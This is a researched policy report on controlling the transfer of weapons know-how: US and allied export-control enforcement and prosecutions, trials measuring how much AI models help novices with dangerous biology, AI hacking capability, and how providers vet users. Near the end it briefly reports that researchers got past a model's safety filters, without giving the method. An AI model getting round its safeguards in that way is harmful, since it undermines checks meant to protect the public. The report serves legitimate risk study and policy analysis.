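The grants were still a reasonable idea, since the two science centers were cheap if they prevented even one weapon. But the histories strengthen GAO's complaint about targeting. The people most worth keeping at home were experienced specialists, especially intact teams, whose skills could have filled a gap in a program that already worked.

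The conclusion is firmer for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. A nuclear program needs fissile material, which is hard to make, and researchers have a reasonably complete list of the countries that have tried to build nuclear weapons. The evidence on biological weapons comes from a handful of programs, and there is no cross-national comparison like Kroenig's. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would put more effort into making it harder for programs to absorb outside expertise, partly through export controls. A program that has to buy equipment from many sellers may find that the pieces do not work together, and will then need the experience it was trying to do without.

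## Export controls on know-how and how they were enforced

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley saw export controls as a way to keep equipment from buyers, but governments also apply them to know-how. Most public evidence on how this works comes from the United States, where auditors have examined the system repeatedly since 2000. They learned a lot about what officials failed to check but almost nothing about how many transfers the rules prevented.

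### How the law came to cover knowledge

A ban on exporting a machine achieves little if the buyer can get the drawings and build one, so the US Export Control Act of 1949 covered technical data as well as goods. Today the State Department controls military items and the "technical data" needed to design, make, operate or repair them. The Commerce Department controls dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and the "technology" needed to develop, produce or use them.

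GAO's *Export Controls* (2022) explains that under both sets of rules, a person can release such knowledge by speaking or writing to a foreigner, so explaining a design in conversation counts as much as mailing the blueprint. Letting a foreigner inspect an item closely enough to learn how it works can also release the knowledge.

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a 1979 act defined some transfers within the United States as exports, such as those to affiliates of controlled countries. Commerce's regulations went further and included releases to any foreign national who was not a permanent resident.

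Rules about data don't stop a person from going abroad without documents and helping in person. The State Department therefore also controls "defense services", which include training foreign forces, wherever the American is. Commerce forbids Americans to knowingly support a foreign nuclear, chemical, biological or missile program without a licence, even if the support involves no American products. In October 2022 it used the same approach against China's advanced chip industry, restricting services by Americans as well as equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs Commerce's export controls, reported in its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* that China's main chipmakers then scaled back their plans. The bureau did not try to separate the effect of losing American staff from that of losing American equipment.

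The European Union controls the export of know-how as "technical assistance", which includes instruction, advice and training, even by telephone. Suppliers need permission if the assistance relates to listed items that may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. The European Commission counted 144 penalties for breaches of export control rules in 2024, up from 122 in 2023, but that total covers goods as well as assistance.

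### A foreign student on a controlled project

Suppose a graduate student from China wants to join a project at an American university to improve a laser sensor. The university first has to work out which department's rules apply. If the sensor is for a missile, the university must ask the State Department, which considers every citizenship the student has ever held. If the sensor is a commercial one that also has military uses, the university must ask the Commerce Department, which considers only the student's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

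Under the Commerce rules described in GAO's *Export Controls* (2011), the university checks whether the technology is on the control list, whether sending it to China would require a licence, and whether any exception applies. If the university needs a licence, it must get one before the student reads the documents or hears a colleague explain them. The application describes the technology and its intended use, and includes the student's résumé, visa type and list of publications.

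Commerce then consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. In 2002 its officials told GAO that they also considered whether the applicant meant to stay in the United States, for example because family members lived there. A licence usually lasted two years and came with conditions, such as a ban on using powerful computers unsupervised or on seeing data about advanced microprocessors.

The student can usually take part without a licence if the team is free to publish its results and intends to. The student would lose that exemption by joining a company to develop a secret commercial product, even though they might learn much the same things there.

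The exemption does not cover everything the student might see. If the laboratory uses a controlled machine, the manufacturer's confidential technical information may still require a licence. But Commerce counts information as "use" technology only if it is enough to do all six of the following: install, operate, maintain, repair, overhaul and refurbish the machine. The student can therefore learn to operate the machine without a licence. Commerce wanted researchers to be able to run equipment without learning enough to copy it.

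Commerce's inspector general found this definition confusing, and Commerce's staff had trouble applying it. The National Institutes of Health followed the staff's guidance and applied for 37 deemed-export licences. Commerce spent 17 months processing them before telling the institutes that they no longer needed to apply, although the definition had not changed. The rule also does not limit the tacit knowledge the student gains from running the machine.

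### Why published knowledge is exempt

American export controls generally do not cover published information, what universities teach in their courses, or the results of fundamental research. The Commerce Department defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons.

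One reason for the exemption is that there is little point in forbidding a professor to tell a foreign student what the student can read in a journal. Another is that American science depends on open exchange and on researchers from abroad. Requiring licenses for publications would also raise constitutional problems, because the government would be deciding in advance what people may say. In 1985 President Reagan directed the government to classify any federally funded fundamental research it needed to keep secret, and to leave the rest unrestricted as far as the law allowed.

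Universities have strongly defended the exemption. When the Commerce Department considered stricter rules in the mid-2000s, many scientists argued that the changes could seriously disrupt research, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (2006). The federation also noted that GAO criticized the government's oversight of universities that year but did not identify any violations at a university.

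The exemption leaves some useful weapons knowledge uncontrolled, because it can appear in ordinary journals, as Danilenko's measuring technique did. But an American in his position would have needed a licence to help Iran apply the technique to a weapon. The controls therefore apply mainly to personal help. That is sensible, given how little the staff at Stepnogorsk could do with documents alone, but personal help is much harder for officials to monitor than publication.

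### What the auditors found

In fiscal year 2001, the Commerce Department approved 822 applications for deemed-export licences and rejected three. Chinese citizens accounted for 73 percent of the approvals, while 77 licences were for Russians and 19 for Iranians. About 90 percent of the licences were for electronics, computers, or telecommunications and information security.

Almost none of these people were learning about nuclear technology. Between 2004 and 2009, only one person received a licence in the nuclear and marine categories combined, while materials, chemicals, microorganisms and toxins made up about 5 percent of the total. Other rules, including secrecy laws and the State Department's controls, cover some of the most sensitive knowledge. Commerce's record is mostly about advanced civilian technology, so it is only indirect evidence about weapons scientists.

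Because Commerce rejected so few applications, the conditions it put on licences mattered a great deal. Defense Department officials said they would have opposed many of the applications if not for the conditions, and they assumed Commerce was checking that companies complied. But Commerce's enforcement staff rarely visited the companies. Commerce officials told GAO that the system relied on companies being honest, that their staff could not tell whether a chip's features were smaller than a licence allowed, and that they could not monitor conversations between colleagues. GAO recommended a monitoring program. Commerce started one in fiscal year 2006 and dropped it after 2007, citing its budget and other priorities.

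Finding employers who should have applied was harder still. In 2001 Commerce's analysts screened about 54,000 visa applications from abroad and sent 160 leads to field offices, but they had no system for tracking what happened to those leads. They did not screen people already in the country who changed their immigration status to take a job. GAO counted at least 15,000 such people from countries of concern in scientific and technical occupations that year.

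By 2009 Commerce was screening only 150 visa applications a year, and that year they produced one lead. Officials said that relying on intelligence and tips led to better investigations, but they gave GAO no documents to support this. The old method did have a low yield, with only one lead for every 340 applications. But the number of leads had fallen from 160 to one, and nobody had shown that the earlier leads were worthless.

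GAO's comparison of skilled-worker visas with deemed-export licences is its most striking, but also its weakest. Between 2004 and 2009, the United States approved about 1.05 million visas for skilled workers from 13 countries of concern in fields such as engineering and biology. Commerce issued deemed-export licences covering only 3,178 people from those countries, or 0.3 percent. But GAO acknowledged that most of these workers may not have needed a licence, and the average is misleading because the rate varied widely by country. One country had about 818,000 visas and 444 people with licences, or one licensed person for every 1,840 visas. Another had about 149,000 visas and 2,184 people with licences, or one for every 68. GAO named neither country, but the first is probably India, whose citizens could receive some controlled technology without a licence.

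The fines are better evidence that some unlicensed transfers took place. In those six years Commerce fined 14 companies about $2.3 million in total, or roughly $164,000 each on average. Officials and company representatives also told GAO that many small and mid-sized companies, particularly in biotechnology, had never heard of the deemed-export rules. Commerce planned to contact about 300 companies and universities in 2007 and 2008 but reached only about 11 percent. In 2022 GAO found that Commerce was still not using any risk analysis to choose which universities to approach.

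### Leaving deemed exports out

When Commerce restricted exports of advanced chip technology to China in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports, which are releases of technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. An American chip company could show the technology to a Chinese engineer in California without a licence, but needed one to send it to an engineer in Shanghai. The agencies involved had concluded that access to foreign talent helped national security more than a licensing rule would, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024).

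The inspector general did not dispute that judgment but asked what would replace the licences. Commerce was relying partly on companies to control who saw their technology. It argued that they had every reason to do so because a leak could ruin them, but it had no program to check whether their controls worked. Companies do have a real incentive to protect commercial secrets, but they have less incentive to protect knowledge that would help a foreign military and not a competitor.

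For ordinary licensing, the same audit examined 76 of the 17,801 applications that Commerce had approved for exports to China over five years, and found that all 76 approvals followed the rules. This is good evidence that the staff processed applications correctly, but it is not evidence about people who never applied.

### The professor, the hackers and the pilots

J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to improve the flight of drones. In 2008 a federal jury convicted him of giving two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to controlled technical data, and of taking such data on a trip to China. The university's export control officer had warned him about the rules. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011. The court held that prosecutors had to prove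 Roth knew his conduct was illegal, but not that he knew the technology was on the State Department's list of controlled items.

Roth's case shows that a professor can go to prison for how a laboratory divides up its work, even if he has not sold anything to a foreign government. Other professors presumably took notice. The case did not establish that the data helped China or Iran. It was also easier to prove than most leaks would be, because there was a government contract, a paper trail and a foreign trip.

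The Emirates case is closer to a sale of expertise. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke had worked for American intelligence agencies or the military, then for an American company licensed by the State Department to provide cyber services in the United Arab Emirates. Around 2016 they moved to an Emirati company that paid better and had no such licence. According to the Justice Department, they ignored repeated warnings that they needed a licence, and helped build tools that could break into phones without the owner clicking on anything.

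In September 2021 they agreed to pay a combined $1.685 million, cooperate with the authorities and give up any chance of a future American security clearance. In return, prosecutors deferred the charges, so nobody went to prison. The agreement established that hacking for a foreign government can be a defense service. It is a weaker deterrent than Roth's sentence because a rich employer could offer enough to cover the fine. The Emirates had also already benefited from their work for about three years.

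China recruited former Western military pilots through companies that included a flight school in South Africa. In October 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence said up to 30 former British military pilots had gone to train Chinese forces, reportedly for as much as £240,000 a year. Officials had no evidence that any had broken the Official Secrets Act. The act protects secrets, but much of what the pilots offered was skill and familiarity with how Western air forces fight.

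The United States had a more suitable law. That same month, Australian police acted on a US government request and arrested Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine pilot who had become an Australian citizen. American prosecutors accuse him of training Chinese military pilots without a licence in South Africa between 2010 and 2012, including in aircraft carrier landings, for about 88,000 Australian dollars. He denies the charges. Australia approved his extradition in December 2024, and he challenged the decision in court. The arrest came ten years after the alleged training ended, too late to prevent any transfer of skills to the Chinese pilots.

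Commerce also put the South African school on its Entity List in June 2023, so suppliers needed a licence to send it American goods. This at least targeted the recruiter rather than one pilot at a time. But in June 2024 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly warned that China was still recruiting current and former military staff.

### Australia's law on former defense staff

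In 2024 Australia passed the Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets Act, which requires former defense staff to get permission before they work for a foreign military or government, with exemptions for some close partners. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone passed on a secret. The act also restricts military training by other Australians, and the maximum penalty is 20 years in prison. Separate legislation that year gave Australia its own deemed-export offense.

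A job is much easier to prove than a conversation, since it usually involves a contract, payments and travel. The permission requirement also gives honest pilots a clear point at which to ask about a job, which might have helped any who believed that the South African school was training civilians. But the rule covers many people who have nothing dangerous to teach, and officials have to sort them from the rest. The public record does not yet show whether the law has prevented any sale of military expertise. A small number of prosecutions could mean either that people obeyed the law or that violators were not caught.

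### What the numbers leave out

The same problem affects licensing statistics. In fiscal year 2023, Commerce approved 85 percent of all export licence applications, denied 2 percent and returned 13 percent without a decision. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the approval rate depends on how one counts the returned applications. If they are excluded, the rate rises to 98 percent. But companies have little reason to apply for a licence they expect the government to refuse, so a strict system could also have a high approval rate.

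Estimating how many transfers the rules stopped requires knowing how many people would have shared controlled knowledge without the rules, and how many shared it anyway. The licensing records cover neither group. An intelligence assessment that GAO cited in 2006 described the cost of foreign access to sensitive American technology as "significant but unquantifiable".

The burden on business is easier to measure. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 35 percent of surveyed companies complained about delays in deemed-export licences. The council represents companies that want faster approvals, so its survey is better evidence that companies are dissatisfied with the delays than that the licences are unnecessary.

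The Commerce Department has become much more active against illegal exports in general. Its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. One defendant, Yuksel Senbol, received 15 months in prison in a case that involved passing Air Force technical data to a foreign national. Many other defendants had dealt in goods such as firearms and aircraft parts. The bureau also completed 1,840 checks on how foreign customers used American products, nearly all after delivery.

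Roth's trip to China, the hackers' jobs and Duggan's alleged payments all left traces that a private conversation would not, so these cases are probably as skewed a sample as the known sales of weapons expertise. The risk of prosecution is a good reason to refuse for someone who wants to keep a career and stay in their home country, much as the risk of losing Western partners was for some of the biologists who turned Iran down. It is a much weaker reason for someone who can answer a foreign engineer's questions by encrypted message without signing a contract.

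## Experiments on whether AI models supply dangerous expertise

Nobody ever ran an experiment to measure how much a hired scientist helped a weapons program. The histories compare countries that differed in many ways, and no government would have assigned Soviet experts to weapons programs at random. Researchers can run something close to that experiment with an AI model by giving it to half of a group of volunteers, giving the other half only an internet connection, and comparing how far each half gets.

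### How researchers measure uplift

The quantity they want is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a dangerous task with an AI model than with the other resources they have. Researchers often report it as a ratio:

uplift = success rate with a model ÷ success rate without one.

A ratio of 3 could mean a rise from 1 percent to 3 percent or from 30 percent to 90 percent, so the underlying rates matter as much as the ratio.

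The cheapest evidence comes from written tests, in which a model answers questions about laboratory problems and researchers compare its score with specialists' scores. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This is good evidence that the model had knowledge a beginner lacks, but it doesn't show that a beginner could get that knowledge from the model or use it in a laboratory. Written tests also become less informative as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many of the tasks no longer reveal much, although recent models had improved most on difficult tasks that may matter for real risks.

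Other researchers give people a model and grade the answers or plans they write with it. The most expensive method is a randomized trial in a working laboratory, where participants must produce something an examiner can measure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from these different kinds of study, because finding information, planning an experiment and carrying it out are separate abilities.

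### Large gains at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments hard biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Some had access to several leading models of 2025, and the others had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5 percent with only the internet and a little over 17 percent with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's headline figure, that people with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones).

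Experts had taken four of the tests, and the novices with models outscored them on three. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices averaged 28 percent with models and 5 percent without, while experts averaged 22 percent. The novices' advantage over experts may have come partly from time, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices could work much longer. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49 percent and the novices with models scored 25 percent.

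The models made no difference on one set of tasks. Both groups had received the scientific paper the tasks were based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left little for a model to add. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks came from models helping participants find information. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

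AI companies have run their own trials on written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the results (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In 2024 Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 among 30 experts. In 2025 it reported that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, and that the ratio for the smaller Sonnet 4 was 1.70. The Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model under stricter safeguards. The change from 2024 to 2025 probably reflects real progress, but the trials differed in design, and a better written plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out.

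### 153 novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether such gains carry over to physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. They attempted five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus.

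Seventy-seven of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, and everyone had four hours of training in how to use such models. Nobody taught the participants the laboratory techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

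Hong and colleagues' preregistered main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

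The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The trial's planners had assumed success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence against a very large effect on novices in 2025, but it is still consistent with a moderate one.

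The secondary results weakly suggest a small benefit. In the group with models, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, a basic laboratory skill, compared with 55 percent in the other group. This difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059), even on a test that looked only for improvement. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, a significant difference. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. No other individual task showed a significant difference.

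When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. These results overlap, because people who get past an early stage are counted again at later ones, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after low success rates had weakened the planned ones, so it is less trustworthy than the main result.

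The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials already in it, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because they could work only four hours a day and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. A committed group would have more time and might include someone with experience.

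### How much the result should change anyone's mind

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. The median forecast was 12 percent success without models and 27 percent with them. The 17 virology experts were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 percent. People with a record of accurate forecasting on other subjects came closest, at 8 and 16 percent. The groups were small, but the virologists, who had the most hands-on knowledge, seem to have underestimated how hard the work would be for a beginner, perhaps because skills that have become automatic are easy to overlook.

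After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They also predicted that 7 percent of people with models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. They had been badly wrong the first time and may now have overcorrected.

The bigger problem is that the models are old. Participants mostly used the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation, and GPT-5 arrived only in August, late in the trial. By the end of 2026 those models were several generations old. In METR's account, one of the trial's senior authors explained that laboratory evidence lags because the study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. A company usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and selling it. The author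 also warned that such trials may understate what a model can do in the real world, because participants may be slow to learn to use it well and other developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful.

One small trial from November 2026 suggests that novices still struggle even with a model's help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes giving 20 novices five hours to write a laboratory plan for a dangerous biological project. Half used Reflection's new model, Beam, and half used Kimi K3, a rival model. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. No group worked without a model, so the trial cannot measure how much the models add to what novices could do with the internet alone, and five hours is very little time. But the scores are evidence against the view that a current model can turn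 a random beginner into a competent planner in an afternoon.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The laboratory trial seemed at first to confirm the importance of tacit knowledge, because most of the novices failed even with access to models that could explain the science. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how a technique should look.

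Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a different account of one of the core tasks. Their team, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, reexamined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Participants began the task by choosing materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several options, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of the 60 completed the task.

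This changes the apparent size of the hands-on barrier:

- 12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21 percent success at the bench, on the original count
- 12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41 percent, on the corrected count.

More than half of the 60 had gone wrong before manual skill could matter. In the transcripts, models often gave them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better, and they expect a new trial to find more uplift.

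That seems likely for this task, though 41 percent is probably too high for everyone else. The people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the rest, in which case they would also have done better at the lab work. Even after the correction, 17 people who had made the right choices still failed.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of the Soviet anthrax plant shows how little its staff could do with documents alone. The same author's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that a model's instructions have the same limits as those documents. They are explicit knowledge, so they do not give people the skill to carry them out or the judgment to adapt them to local conditions. Beginners cannot tell when the instructions are wrong, and even experts, who can, still have to test the advice in a laboratory.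 Most studies of AI look only at the early work of making a dangerous organism, but a weapon also requires production, storage and a means of delivery. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* likewise argues that a source of information adds less if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel and years of practice.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, make the best recent case against this view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They accept that expert judgment takes years to acquire, including the ability to diagnose a failure nobody has described before. But they argue that people also use "tacit knowledge" for much simpler abilities, such as measuring liquids or keeping equipment sterile. A beginner can learn these in days with supervision and in weeks without it, and the simplest ways of misusing biology require nothing more advanced. They point to the roughly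 131,500 people who earned biology degrees in the United States in 2022 and to the high school students who enter genetic engineering competitions.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that tacit knowledge is a smaller obstacle than safety assessments assume, and that models can already guide a motivated user toward a biological weapon. They support this with examples rather than a trial with a comparison group, so their evidence is stronger on what a model can explain than on what a user can do with its help.

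Hong's trial provides some evidence for both sides. More than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells in eight weeks with no teacher, as Jia and colleagues would predict. Hong and his co-authors had expected that task to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. But only about one in 15 of the novices without models completed all three core tasks, so being able to learn each simple skill did not mean they could learn enough of them in time. Jia and her co-authors cite biology students as evidence, but those students have teachers, unlike the novices in Hong's trial.

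The reanalysis is also awkward for both sides. It supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that novices cannot spot errors, since dozens of people made a wrong choice and carried it through to lab work. But it makes that claim less reassuring, because if a beginner's main weakness is failing to notice bad advice, that weakness matters less as the advice improves. A lack of manual skill would be harder to overcome. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much of the remaining failure comes from a lack of manual skill and how much from problems with information. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would go a long way toward settling this.

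A model might also remove the need for manual skill instead of teaching it. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had models write instructions for a laboratory robot, and in three experiments the robot assembled DNA correctly by following a model's instructions. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have described in *Nature* a laboratory where AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, plan experiments and run the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, thinks such laboratories can reduce the skill that a user needs. But people built the Shanghai Jiao Tong laboratory, kept it supplied and repaired its equipment, and it worked only with DNA and related molecules, not with living cells. The staff, instead of the user, held much of the tacit knowledge. A buyer of weapons expertise would need either people able to build such a laboratory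 or access to an existing one, whose provider can screen users.

Results were similar for specialized design software. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and found that they were good at naming the right program for a simple job but ran the programs unreliably. Giving the models more biological detail did not consistently help.

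### The risk judgements of 2026

Anthropic has published two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model between the two thresholds, but noted "some uncertainty" about the higher one. Anthropic made the same judgement about Claude Opus 5. In September 2026 it also treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

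A company can treat its models as dangerous in a beginner's hands without contradicting the best trial, which found no significant uplift. The trial tested much older models, and treating a model as CB-1 means deciding to apply safeguards before anyone has proved them necessary. The lower threshold also covers people with some technical background, who should be better than complete novices at recognizing a bad answer.

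The higher threshold, which concerns whether a model could replace a scarce specialist, is closer to the fear of 1992. The histories suggest that a specialist's advice helps most in a program that already has competent staff, and there is the least experimental evidence about such people. METR notes that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run, since experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. A state program might get a smaller relative boost from a model than a beginner would, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out, and still pose a greater danger because it has the laboratories to use the help.

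Outsiders have mostly questioned Anthropic's tests rather than its conclusions. MCNAIR, which reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, found that Anthropic had apparently introduced no new automated test for the higher threshold since May 2026, and urged it to run more trials with people and let third parties assess the risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the later model, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model fell short of the threshold but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stay below the higher threshold, which would bring stricter safeguards, so outside testing is more valuable here than for the lower threshold it already accepts.

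### Hacking, where the model can do the work

Absorption, the step on which so many weapons programs failed, nearly disappears in hacking because the tools, the target and the finished attack are all software. A model can write an attack, run it, read the error message and try again, with no human skill in between. Turning a biologist's advice into a weapon still requires someone to do the physical work.

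Someone attacking software usually first finds a flaw, such as a mistake that lets a program read data it should not, and then writes code that exploits it to take control of the system. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that the model's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

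Mythos Preview's clearer improvement was therefore in turning known flaws into working attacks, the part of hacking that most resembles absorption. A known flaw, like a weapons design, is of little use to someone who cannot turn it into something that works. In biology, by contrast, models have so far been much better at supplying knowledge than at turning it into a result. The improvement in hacking is worrying for the many organizations that are slow to fix flaws after they become public, since an attacker can start from the published description.

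Later models have been more capable. Anthropic launched its next generation in June and wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the models' hacking ability could cause serious damage without safeguards. In September, Mythos 5.1 matched or beat its predecessor across the company's hacking tests. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company was selling one underlying model under two names, with strong biology and hacking safeguards on the version open to everyone.

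Evidence about hacking is also easier to collect. A tester can let a model attack a copy of real software and see within hours whether the attack works. Hong's team needed eight weeks and a laboratory to test a substitute for the dangerous task. Test systems still differ from real ones, which may have staff watching for intruders, and a real attacker also has to choose a target, stay hidden and make use of what the attack obtains. But an employer like the Emirati company that hired former American intelligence staff could now get part of their work from a model without recruiting anyone.

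## How AI providers screen customers, and what the record shows

Every question passes through an AI provider's systems, but the provider often knows little about who is asking. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models. The company shut out all users because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. During 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI expanded programs that check who customers are as well as what they ask.

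### Filters for everyone

Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, which are separate programs that check questions and answers for forbidden subjects. If a classifier flags a question to Claude Fable 5, a weaker model answers it instead.

Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it chose to start with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release Fable 5 while it worked on a narrower one. AI researchers complained as soon as they learned that the company was rerouting questions about biology, chemistry and security, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. IntuitionLabs, a vendor of AI services, reports that an August update cut the number of rerouted biology questions by roughly 85 percent. If people kept asking the same kinds of questions, about 85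 of every 100 biology questions rerouted at first were ones Anthropic later decided it did not need to reroute. The figure does not show how many dangerous questions either version missed.

Fable models block professional biology and drug development questions. Anthropic told researchers in *Expanding support for scientists* that it was working with the US government to set up an access program for them.

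Filters also let through some requests they should block. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic then trained a classifier that it said blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but that figure does not cover techniques that nobody has reported.

### From a guest list to an application form

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to organizations it chose. It named 11 partners in *Project Glasswing* (2026), including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar one.

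By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said the slow part was now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws the model found. It also expected hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers to need such tools, far too many to select by hand.

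In October, Anthropic therefore began taking applications for three tiers of trusted access, which gives vetted customers capabilities that are blocked for everyone else. The table summarizes the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | Analyzing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorized test attacks and the tools for them | Authorized test attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software |
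| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations whose testers do mainly offensive work | Organizations authorized to test such systems |
| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | A professional record, such as accreditation or certified testers | An in-depth review with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

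An individual must show a physical passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization must give its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access requires evidence that is harder to fabricate. A small testing firm without accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent test report, contract or client reference.

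Approval covers only work on the customer's own systems, and serving clients requires a separate application. Some activities, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier. The program loosens only the hacking safeguards, so a power company's security team gets no extra help with biology. Members of Project Glasswing move into Specialized Access.

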